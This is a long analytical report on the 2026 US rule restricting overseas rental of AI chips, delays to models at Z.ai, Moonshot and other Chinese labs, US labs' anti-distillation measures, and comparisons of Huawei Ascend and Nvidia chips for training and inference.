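So the answer probably depends on who ordered the hardware under each contract, who controlled it and whether anyone else could use it. The same facts matter in the dispute over Moonshot's use of GB300s in Thailand. If BIS is right about a project, the operator cannot undo a past offence by stopping the service by February. If BIS is wrong, it can still withhold new chips, but it has no violation to punish.

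### Doubts about enforcement

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises questions about whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule, how it chose the five countries and what compliance will cost. The capacity problem arises because BIS now has to find out how servers are used. Shipments leave customs papers and serial numbers, but records of use are held mainly by the operator and the tenant, who may both prefer not to share them.

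The rule makes companies do this work, and an honest operator can check a tenant's ownership. It is much harder to find out who is behind a shell company with nominee owners, or who is using capacity that a reseller bought wholesale and rented out. The record on physical shipments isn't encouraging. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, according to SemiAnalysis's data, more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That would be enough to power roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and network.

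Supporters of the rule can answer that large clusters are harder to hide than crates of servers. A training cluster needs a building, a power contract, lenders and a maintenance agreement, and many of the people involved have reason to fear US penalties. An operator that loses access to Nvidia's next generation of chips may lose its business. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the US export-control system, which gives their governments a reason to help.

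Early evidence supports this view for openly negotiated contracts. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, more than two months before existing services needed a licence. Some of the delayed business may return if BIS grants licences. The figure also can't show how many tenants have moved to a reseller or changed the name on the contract. BIS is least likely to find those whose new contracts stay below 12,000,000 TPP at each site.

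## Delayed models at Z.ai, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies

By late November, there were reports of model delays at several Chinese companies. Anonymous insiders described the problems at Z.ai and Moonshot AI to Reuters and The Information, while executives at Tencent and Alibaba commented publicly when they announced their quarterly results on 18 and 19 November.

Besides the chip rule, American labs' efforts to make their models harder to distil seem to have caused some of the delays. Those efforts began in September, two months before the United States restricted chip rentals.

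### Z.ai

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, according to the Reuters story carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of the two people attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new limits on computing power could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

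The chip rule is unlikely to have caused the missed November date, because BIS announced it only on 16 November and existing rentals can continue until February. On 22 November 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, already gave December as the expected date and described Chinese developers as short of both funding and computing power. A shortage of chips may therefore have contributed to the delay before the rule did. But Reuters' source gave only the safeguards as a specific cause of the delay so far, and the rule was a threat to the new date. Some later accounts do not make this distinction. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg Technology programme, attributes the delay to the latest restrictions.

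On 23 November Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. The company says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If so, the delay to GLM-5.5 hurts Z.ai less than the difference in size suggests. GLM-5.5 is also much more vulnerable to a chip shortage, because a model four times as large takes about four times as much computing power to pre-train, if it is trained on the same number of tokens and uses the same share of its parameters for each.

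Z.ai has one advantage over Moonshot. It has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

### Moonshot AI

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. Moonshot was showing Kimi K3 in Shanghai in July 2026, so its usual pace would put Kimi K4 in about January 2027. A one-year interval would move it to around mid-2027. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) notes that all of these dates come from insiders.

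Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents most of its best chips. According to Parekh's summary of The Information's reporting, the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips came through data centres outside China, and those chips were vital to training K3. For China as a whole, the share of rented computing power is probably much lower. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, an Associated Press story (Chan, 2026), cites a think-tank study from October, before the rule, which projected that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

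Moonshot has stepped up its search for capacity in Europe, where the rule applies too, and made plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

A complete loss of access is still only the worst case. BIS may grant some licences, and Moonshot can still rent compute below the threshold, though that would do little to help pre-train a successor to K3.

### Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent has given the clearest public statement that the rule will slow a model's training. On the company's earnings call on 18 November, its president, Martin Lau, said everyone in China now had less advanced computing power, regardless of when they had started leasing or building capacity abroad. 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the call, reports that Lau considered some effect on training unavoidable and said the next version of Hunyuan, Tencent's family of models, might take longer. Lau blamed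 the shortage of computing power, and the accounts of the call don't mention distillation.

They don't give a new date either. Tencent had released a major version of Hunyuan about every two months in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026), so its delay could be much shorter than the one Moonshot fears. Lau also said that Tencent's training was becoming more efficient each year, which would offset some of the loss.

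*騰訊稱新晶片限制不影響雲端收入，或減慢模型訓練* (陳, 2026) reported that Tencent doesn't expect the rule to materially affect its cloud revenue. This is consistent with Lau's comments about training, since a company can keep selling existing services on the chips it has while its next model falls behind schedule. Lau expected Chinese suppliers to take on more of the inference work over time.

Alibaba reportedly faces slower expansion, but there are no reports of a delayed model. It launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in the same week as its results. Revenue from its AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the July to September quarter, to nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion), and its capital spending rose 60%. But the company warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences. Chinese companies already needed a licence for chips at their own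 overseas sites, so the new rule probably matters most where Alibaba depends on hardware that other companies own.

EconoTimes adds that Alibaba expected cloud growth to slow over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028. Alibaba also said it would train its next model on Chinese chips. Neither statement gives a release date, so it is too early to tell whether the change of hardware will delay the model.

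There seems to be no specific report of a delayed DeepSeek model. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) includes DeepSeek among the companies with stalled flagship models, but its only evidence is an internal estimate of how far Chinese models might fall behind. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thought DeepSeek might be better placed than Z.ai or Moonshot because it had concentrated on efficient design and already used some Huawei chips.

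### The crackdown on distillation

Distilling another company's model can replace some of the most expensive work in post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model may need many attempts at a hard problem to find a good solution. A lab that distills can start from solutions a stronger model has already found. The stronger model's reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the intermediate steps.

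In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. It tied more than 23 million to Moonshot. OpenAI said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning.

US officials made similar accusations in July, alleging that Moonshot had improperly extracted capabilities from American models to build Kimi K3 (Yu, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, 2026). On 8 September three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). An advisory can warn and pressure companies, but it doesn't stop anyone from querying a model; the American labs block access themselves.

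According to Parekh, Chinese researchers told The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable models now had two kinds of safeguards. One is a statistical fingerprint in the text that software can detect but readers wouldn't notice. The other gives suspicious accounts weaker answers. The weaker answers could do more damage than a ban, because a lab that doesn't notice the difference will train its model on them.

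The safeguards have not stopped distillation. After Anthropic tightened its controls, Chinese labs reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an October update of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had benefited from it. By late November Moonshot had switched to models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's had also become harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed the company's work but that the latest Google and Meta models were attractive substitutes.

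Reuters' sources blamed the safeguards for slower work at Moonshot so far, and linked the possible doubling of its release interval to the loss of foreign computing power. They did not say how much delay either had caused. The two problems make each other worse. A lab that can't distil needs more computing power to generate and check its own training data, while a shortage of chips makes distillation more useful because the stronger model's owner has already done much of the computation. Even Z.ai and Moonshot may therefore be unable to say how many weeks they have lost to each problem.

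### The Chinese defence

In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it to make small models from large ones, and it is not illegal in itself. A company can distil its own model without permission, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. The dispute is mainly about whether Chinese labs broke those terms, and how they got access.

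*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no proof of distillation in K3, and that some emphasised the model's technical innovations. Their objection was reasonable in July, but it is weaker now that Anthropic has published figures and a person familiar with Moonshot has told Reuters that safeguards against distillation slowed the company down. The figures come from a competitor, though, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved by training on them.

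An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### The nine-month estimate

In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek researchers thought that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen from about three to six months to nine months if Chinese labs lost all access to distillation.

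The researchers made this estimate weeks before BIS announced its rule, and it is conditional on distillation, not chips. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the estimate, "up to nine months", alongside export controls, Chinese chips and the distillation crackdown, as if the figure covered all of them.

The condition had not been met by the end of November either, since Moonshot was still distilling American models. But the estimate leaves out the loss of rented chips, so the two measures together could delay models by more than nine months.

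It is also unclear from the published accounts of the DeepSeek discussions which tests the researchers relied on, or which of two kinds of gap they measured. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes the two. The backward-looking gap is the time since American labs first had a model as good as China's best one today. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model, which is harder to estimate because it depends on future chips and talent, and on how much AI itself helps researchers. People usually mean the backward-looking gap.

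Even the backward-looking gap fluctuates, because labs release models only every few weeks or months. Suppose a new Chinese model matches what American labs had three months earlier. If no Chinese lab releases a better one for six months, the gap grows to nine months, although no lab has slowed down. If the wait is a year, the gap grows to 15 months.

A longer interval between models at Moonshot may not have the same effect on the national gap, since another Chinese lab could release a better model in the meantime. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found the leading Chinese models much closer to one another than to the American frontier. A delay at one company therefore matters less than a shortage that affects all of them, such as the one Lau described.

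The DeepSeek researchers' starting gap of three to six months agrees with other descriptions from 2026. In July, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put China just a few months behind, compared with up to five years in the past. Sun thinks the gap could widen again over the next two years as American companies adopt more powerful Nvidia chips. That could happen even if Chinese labs keep all their current computing power.

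## What Chinese labs run on Huawei Ascend chips

A Chinese lab that loses its rented Nvidia chips can move work to Huawei's Ascend processors, but "adopting Ascend" can mean four different kinds of work. The least demanding is serving users with a finished model, because each copy of the model runs on its own group of chips and a failed chip stops only that copy. Post-training is harder when it updates all of the model's weights, because the chips must exchange results at every step. Pre-training a small model requires the whole training software to work on Ascend, though only on a modest cluster. Pre-training a flagship model requires tens of thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and one slow machine can hold up thousands of others.

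| Lab | Serving users | Post-training | Pre-training a small model | Pre-training a flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 (company claim) | Possibly V4-Flash (Huawei claim, stage of training not given) | None known | Failed attempt at R2 (press report) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (company claim) | GLM-Image (company claim) | GLM-Image (company claim) | None known |
| Moonshot AI | Exploring other chips (press report) | None known | None known | None known |
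| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 (company claim for Chinese chips; Ascend is an outside inference) | LongCat-2.0 (same) | None known | LongCat-2.0 (same) |

### DeepSeek: the R2 attempt and V4

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run. SemiAnalysis also wrote that using Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next-generation model, but it did not describe a failed run. The attempt predates the Ascend 950 series, so it is only weak evidence about what the newer chips can do.

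DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, on 24 April 2026. It comes in a large version, V4-Pro, and a cheaper one, V4-Flash. Baptista reported for Reuters that DeepSeek had given Huawei early access to the model while withholding it from American chipmakers. Hours after the release, Huawei said that all its Ascend SuperPoDs supported V4 and that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training.

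Huawei didn't say which part of V4's training used its chips. It could have been pre-training, fine-tuning or generating training data. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips and did not say whether it also trained V4 on them. It claimed only that V4 could use Huawei chips for inference, according to World Trade Scanner's *Huawei in AI Partnership with DeepSeek*.

DeepSeek planned to serve V4 on Ascend at scale. It charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash because it was short of high-end computing power. It said V4-Pro's price could fall sharply once Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were widely deployed in the second half of the year.

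DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes some of the tuning for Ascend. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to send tokens to the right experts and collect the results. DeepSeek splits the experts into small groups. While the chips compute with one group, they send tokens to the next and return results from the previous one. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Ascend chips, this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and tasks such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning up to 1.96 times as fast.

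The method also limits how fast the links between chips need to be. In V4-Pro, the chips do 6,144 operations for every byte they exchange with the experts. An Ascend 950 can do about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, by Epoch AI's figures, so the link speed at which communication no longer holds it back is:

10¹⁵ ÷ 6,144 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹ bytes a second, or about 163 gigabytes

Links faster than that would add little to this part of the work. DeepSeek open-sourced the CUDA version of the software but not the Ascend version, so outsiders can check the Nvidia results more easily than the Ascend ones.

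DeepSeek trains its models with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the older Ascend 910C doesn't support directly. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), the company has therefore converted its models to 8-bit integers to run them on that chip. The 950 series supports the floating-point format, so DeepSeek can skip the conversion.

### Liang Wenfeng's leaked talk

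In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, spoke to investors for almost four hours during the company's first outside fundraising, a round of 50 billion yuan according to The Low Down. A transcript leaked in July. The Chinese business site Huxiu published it as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), with a warning that the text came from speech-recognition software, had been edited by AI, and might contain wrong names and numbers.

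DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reported that an institutional investor in the company told China's National Business Daily that the content was authentic. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused a further fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. The transcript is therefore probably genuine, though any single figure in it could be a transcription error.

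Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 chips from Huawei's 950 series. He thought Chinese chips could lose their reputation for poor software within a year, which would leave production capacity as the main obstacle. DeepSeek was also working on a compiler for TileLang, a higher-level programming language, to make it cheaper to adapt models to new chips.

Any 950s that DeepSeek had received by May 2026 were almost certainly 950PRs. Huawei had the 950PR in mass production in the first quarter, but the 950DT was not due until the fourth, according to Epoch AI. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill. It has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT and is a poor fit for decode.

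On paper, a 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so 16,000 of them equal roughly 8,000 H100s. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports that Liang put DeepSeek's total at about 20,000 H100-equivalents, much of it added in the previous two months. It is unclear whether that total included the whole Huawei allocation, but if it did, Ascend would account for about 40% of DeepSeek's computing power.

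Liang reportedly thought a lab would need about 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s for a model on the scale of today's largest. DeepSeek's allocation was 8% of that number of Ascends.

A fleet of 16,000 Ascends would be much more useful for inference than for training. Cunningham estimates that it could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if it mostly ran V4-Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if it ran only V4-Pro. Both ranges include input and output tokens. Based on DeepSeek's estimated revenue and published prices, Cunningham puts demand from its paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. A fleet that mostly ran Flash could probably meet this demand, but one that ran only Pro might not. Users of DeepSeek's free chat service would add to the demand.

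These are estimates of capacity, and DeepSeek has not published how much of its traffic runs on Ascend. In 2025, before the 950 series was available, SemiAnalysis reported that most of DeepSeek's tokens still came from Western hardware.

### Post-training on Ascend

The most detailed public account of training a very large model on Ascend is *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a Chinese research institute that is not one of the leading labs. Its engineers post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs, updating all 1.6 trillion parameters. They used Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a SuperPoD that links 384 chips.

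Utilisation was only 11.67% with the open-source training recipe the engineers started from. Communication between the chips took 52% of the measured time. Sending tokens to the experts took only about 15% of that communication time because the SuperPoD's links are fast. Combining partial results from different chips took nearly half, and passing data between groups of chips that held successive layers of the model took most of the rest.

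V4's sparse attention was another bottleneck. It reduces arithmetic by reading only selected parts of a long text, but the selected data are scattered through memory, and Ascend's software wasn't ready for this design. Locating and moving the data took about a quarter of the computing time, during which the chip's arithmetic units sat mostly idle.

The engineers divided the model differently among the chips, shifted some work to ordinary processors and rewrote the slowest routines, partly with an AI agent they had built for this. These changes raised utilisation to 34.22%, so the same job took about a third of the time. They then trained V4-Pro on operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. The model's average score on four tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%.

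One stage of this work was "continued pre-training", in which the engineers taught a new subject to a model that DeepSeek had already trained. This is much less work than training a model from scratch. Their results also can't show whether DeepSeek itself post-trains V4 on Ascend.

Reinforcement learning should be easier to move to Ascend, since independent copies of the model can generate the attempts it learns from. Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could handle much of its post-training as well as its current inference.

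Huawei has reported utilisation of about 30% for Pangu Ultra, one of its own models, which it trained on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. The Shenzhen engineers achieved a similar figure, but both teams had tuned extensively. A lab that moves to Ascend in a hurry may start nearer 12%, and would then need almost three times as many chips to finish on the same schedule.

### Z.ai

Of the three labs, Z.ai has the clearest claim to have pre-trained a model on Ascend, but that model is small. In January 2026 the company said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator with about 16 billion parameters, entirely on Huawei hardware. The delayed GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters.

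When Z.ai released GLM-5 in February, it said the model could run on Ascend and several other Chinese chips. It was referring to inference, but some accounts misreported this as a claim about training. The paper *SLAI T-Rex* instead lists the GLM-5 team's work among studies tied to training systems built for Nvidia's CUDA or Google's TPU chips.

The new US restrictions on American chips abroad could further delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times. They should not have much effect on a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, so Z.ai probably still depends on Nvidia for at least part of the training. Its new data centre with Chinese chips could take over some of the work, but the company doesn't seem to have announced a flagship model trained there.

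### Moonshot AI

Moonshot's use of Ascend is the least documented. According to World Trade Scanner, Moonshot and DeepSeek are both exploring how to run their models on a wider range of processors, but Moonshot's plans to approach Chinese chipmakers became public only in late November. Moonshot does not appear to have said it trained any Kimi model on Ascend.

Moonshot's reliance on rented Nvidia chips is much better documented. *SLAI T-Rex* groups the Kimi team's published work with the GLM-5 team's. In Cunningham's view, Moonshot and DeepSeek still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

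Serving Kimi on Ascend is a smaller step. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so a Chinese cloud company can adapt a model to Ascend and sell access to it without Moonshot's involvement. If Moonshot's customers switched to that service, Moonshot would have more Nvidia chips free for training but less revenue.

### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

The strongest evidence that a Chinese company can pre-train a very large model without Nvidia chips comes from Meituan, best known for food delivery. In mid-2026 it released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan said it did all of the training on a cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*.

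In the model's documentation, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the company gives enough information to estimate the computing power required. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 48 × 10⁹ × 35 × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

If the model had used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token, it would have needed about 33 times as much computation. This figure is approximate because the rule leaves out some of the work, such as attention and choosing the experts.

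Meituan reports "millions of accelerator-days" of pre-training. Two million would take 50,000 chips 40 days, and three million would take 60. Cunningham estimates about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or roughly 33 days. Meituan has not published the actual duration, the utilisation or the failure rate. It says that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, and that the model's error rate never spiked beyond recovery. If so, the cluster was stable, though it may still have been slow.

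Meituan has not named the chips, and outsiders disagree about what they are. It said that each accelerator had less memory than the 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Cunningham thinks this rules out the Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and the 950 series, which has at least 112. That leaves the Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip from another Chinese company.

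But xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, reports that many people had inferred the 910C from much the same evidence. The 910C has two logic dies with 64 gigabytes of memory each, so it would fit Meituan's description if the company counted each die as an accelerator. The cluster's layout offers some support for this reading. Meituan grouped its chips into superpods of up to 48 machines. With eight chips per machine, that makes 384 chips, the same number as in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses 910Cs. If Meituan did count dies, its 50,000 accelerators would be about 25,000 finished chips.

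Neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed either theory. LongCat is therefore good evidence that Chinese hardware can complete a large pre-training run, but weaker evidence that this run used Ascend chips.

A lab can pre-train a large model and still trail the best ones, as Meituan does with LongCat. Meituan reports that LongCat scores 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. According to Cunningham, independent tests place it lower, near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models.

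### Pre-training a model like Kimi K3 on Ascend

Kimi K3 is a better guide than LongCat to what Moonshot would need. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot has not said how many tokens it trained K3 on, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion, the same as LongCat, and estimates that training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The simple rule gives slightly less, about 2.2 × 10²⁵.

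Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could finish such a run in about 49 days. The estimate doesn't come with a stated number format, but the arithmetic works if each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, half its 8-bit speed and therefore the speed to expect with 16-bit numbers. It also fits utilisation of 30% and a cluster that makes progress 75% of the time, with the rest lost to failures and restarts:

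50,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 0.75 ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second

5.6 × 10¹⁸ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.9 × 10²³ operations a day

2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ 4.9 × 10²³ ≈ 49 days

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. The 75% uptime is the top of Cunningham's range, and at the bottom, 40%, the run would take about 93 days. If utilisation were 11.67%, as in the Shenzhen engineers' first attempt, it would take about 127 days even with 75% uptime. A lab that trained with 8-bit numbers at the utilisation originally assumed could finish in about 25 days. Cunningham's own range for the run's length is 33 to 146 days.

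Nobody has reported such a run. The 950DT was due only in the last quarter of 2026, and LongCat, the closest precedent, needed less than half as much computation.

Developing a flagship model also takes much more computation than the final run. Researchers first test designs and mixtures of training data on many smaller models, and some of those experiments fail. After the final run, they extend the length of text that the model can handle and post-train it. Cunningham estimates that the final run uses a fifth or less of the total, so a K3-scale programme would need at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would occupy the same 50,000 chips for about eight months.

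A lab could move some of the experiments to other Chinese chips and keep its Ascends for the main run. It can't easily combine different makes of chip in one training cluster, because they use different software, number formats and links. Cunningham concludes that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the Ascend 950 class, available for much of a year, could support a mostly Chinese programme on the scale of K3. DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 is far smaller, and the company also needs chips to serve its users.

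## How Ascend chips, clusters and software compare with Nvidia's

The number of Ascend chips needed to replace one Nvidia chip depends on the workload. Nvidia's lead is largest in arithmetic and smaller in memory bandwidth, and the two companies' newest chips may offer about the same bandwidth per dollar.

### Arithmetic, memory and price

The table compares the three main Ascend chips of 2026 with Nvidia's H100 and B300, the latter a Blackwell chip. Arithmetic speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

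| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | about 750 | about 500 | about 500 | 989 | about 2,500 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | no floating-point support | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,979 | about 5,000 |
| 4-bit arithmetic | no support | 2,000 | 2,000 | no support | 13,500 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 128 | 144 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.35 | 8.0 |
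| Estimated price | $26,000 | no public figure | $20,000 (assumption) | $44,000 at launch | $40,000 |

Most of the Ascend figures are Huawei's own, as listed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives many of the others. The 16-bit speed of the 950s and the 8-bit speed of the B300 are estimates based on the assumption that halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed, as it does on the H100.

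The prices are much less certain than the specifications. Huawei has published no authoritative price for the 950DT, and Epoch AI assumes $20,000. The 910C's price follows from Blablová and Rahman's estimate of its speed per dollar.

In 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly for inference, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as either 950. In 16-bit arithmetic, it is about five times as fast, and the 950 is slower than even the older 910C. Huawei gave the 950 two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665, probably because SMIC can make smaller dies with fewer defects. But the 950 supports the shorter number formats that newer models use.

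Nvidia's advantage shrinks once price enters the calculation. In 4-bit operations per second per dollar, the two chips compare as follows:

B300: 13,500 trillion ÷ $40,000 ≈ 0.34 trillion

950DT: 2,000 trillion ÷ $20,000 = 0.10 trillion

That is a gap of about 3.4 to one. Both chips deliver the same memory bandwidth per dollar, 0.2 gigabytes a second, because the B300 has twice the bandwidth at twice the price.

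Both results depend on the assumed price. If the 950DT cost $30,000, the B300 would provide about five times as much arithmetic per dollar and 1.5 times as much bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT would have to cost about $5,900 to match the B300's arithmetic per dollar. The chip price also leaves out the extra links, racks and floor space that using more chips requires.

The 950DT's memory size is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that the chips shipping in 2026 have 96 gigabytes, since Chinese manufacturers are more likely to be mass-producing the shorter memory stacks that this version needs. Huawei lists the same bandwidth for both versions, but the 96-gigabyte one would hold a third as much memory as a B300.

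### Two versions of the Ascend 950

The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies but different memory. PR stands for "prefill and recommendation" and DT for "decode and training", according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

Huawei probably split the design because it could not get enough high-bandwidth memory. At the start of 2026, China's leading memory maker, CXMT, produced too little to supply hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips, but it made plenty of LPDDR, a cheaper, slower type of memory. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be high-bandwidth memory.

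Slow memory has little effect on prefill, but it limits the speed of decode. Suppose a chip holds 100 gigabytes of weights and must read all of them for every token it writes. For a single user, the 950PR needs at least 62.5 milliseconds per token, so it can write at most 16 tokens a second. The 950DT needs at least 25 milliseconds, so it can write up to 40. An operator can therefore process prompts on 950PRs and pass the stored results to 950DTs, which write the answers.

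Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 is much like the 950PR. It has the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth, and Epoch AI suspects that American labs use it for prefill as well.

The division of labour also affects how to read performance claims. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance* reports the chip's launch in an accelerator card. But the H20's memory is 2.5 times as fast, so the H20 may still be better for decode.

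The 950DT arrived much later. The first cluster built on it started work in mid-November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The project cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) and is meant for customers outside China.

### Liang Wenfeng's four-to-one claim

In the leaked investor talk, Liang reportedly equated DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Digital Citizen reports the broader claim that Huawei's systems can replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks by using four Huawei chips for each Nvidia chip.

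Cunningham tested the ratio with a model of the hardware and got a different answer for each kind of work:

- about two to one in memory size and bandwidth
- three to five to one in raw arithmetic and inference
- eight to ten to one in frontier training

The memory ratio comes from the specifications of the GB300 and the 950DT. For inference, Cunningham modelled how many tokens each system could generate while answering every user at an acceptable speed. Across DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, the modelled output of one GB300 matched that of 2.9 to 3.3 950DTs.

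A SemiAnalysis benchmark provides a rough check. It showed that a rack of 72 GB300s could process about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. Cunningham's realistic estimate for V4-Pro on 16,000 Ascends works out at 190 to 300 million per chip. On these figures, a GB300 processes 3.7 to 5.7 times as many tokens as an Ascend. The true ratio is probably lower, because the Nvidia test had shorter prompts, faster settings and software tuned for its chips. Four to one is a reasonable planning figure for inference on the 950DT.

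However, DeepSeek's own allocation probably consisted of 950PRs. A GB300 has five times the memory bandwidth of a 950PR, so the four-to-one ratio seems to overrate Huawei's chips for decode.

The training estimate depends most on assumptions. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days for a run on the scale of Kimi K3, while the same number of GB300s could theoretically finish in around five. That implies the following useful speed for each GB300:

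2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 5 × 86,400) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

This is about 44% of the chip's 16-bit peak. The 950DT's figure is only 23% of its peak, after failures and restarts. In the model, Nvidia's fivefold advantage in peak performance becomes nearly tenfold because its chips achieve about twice the share of their peak.

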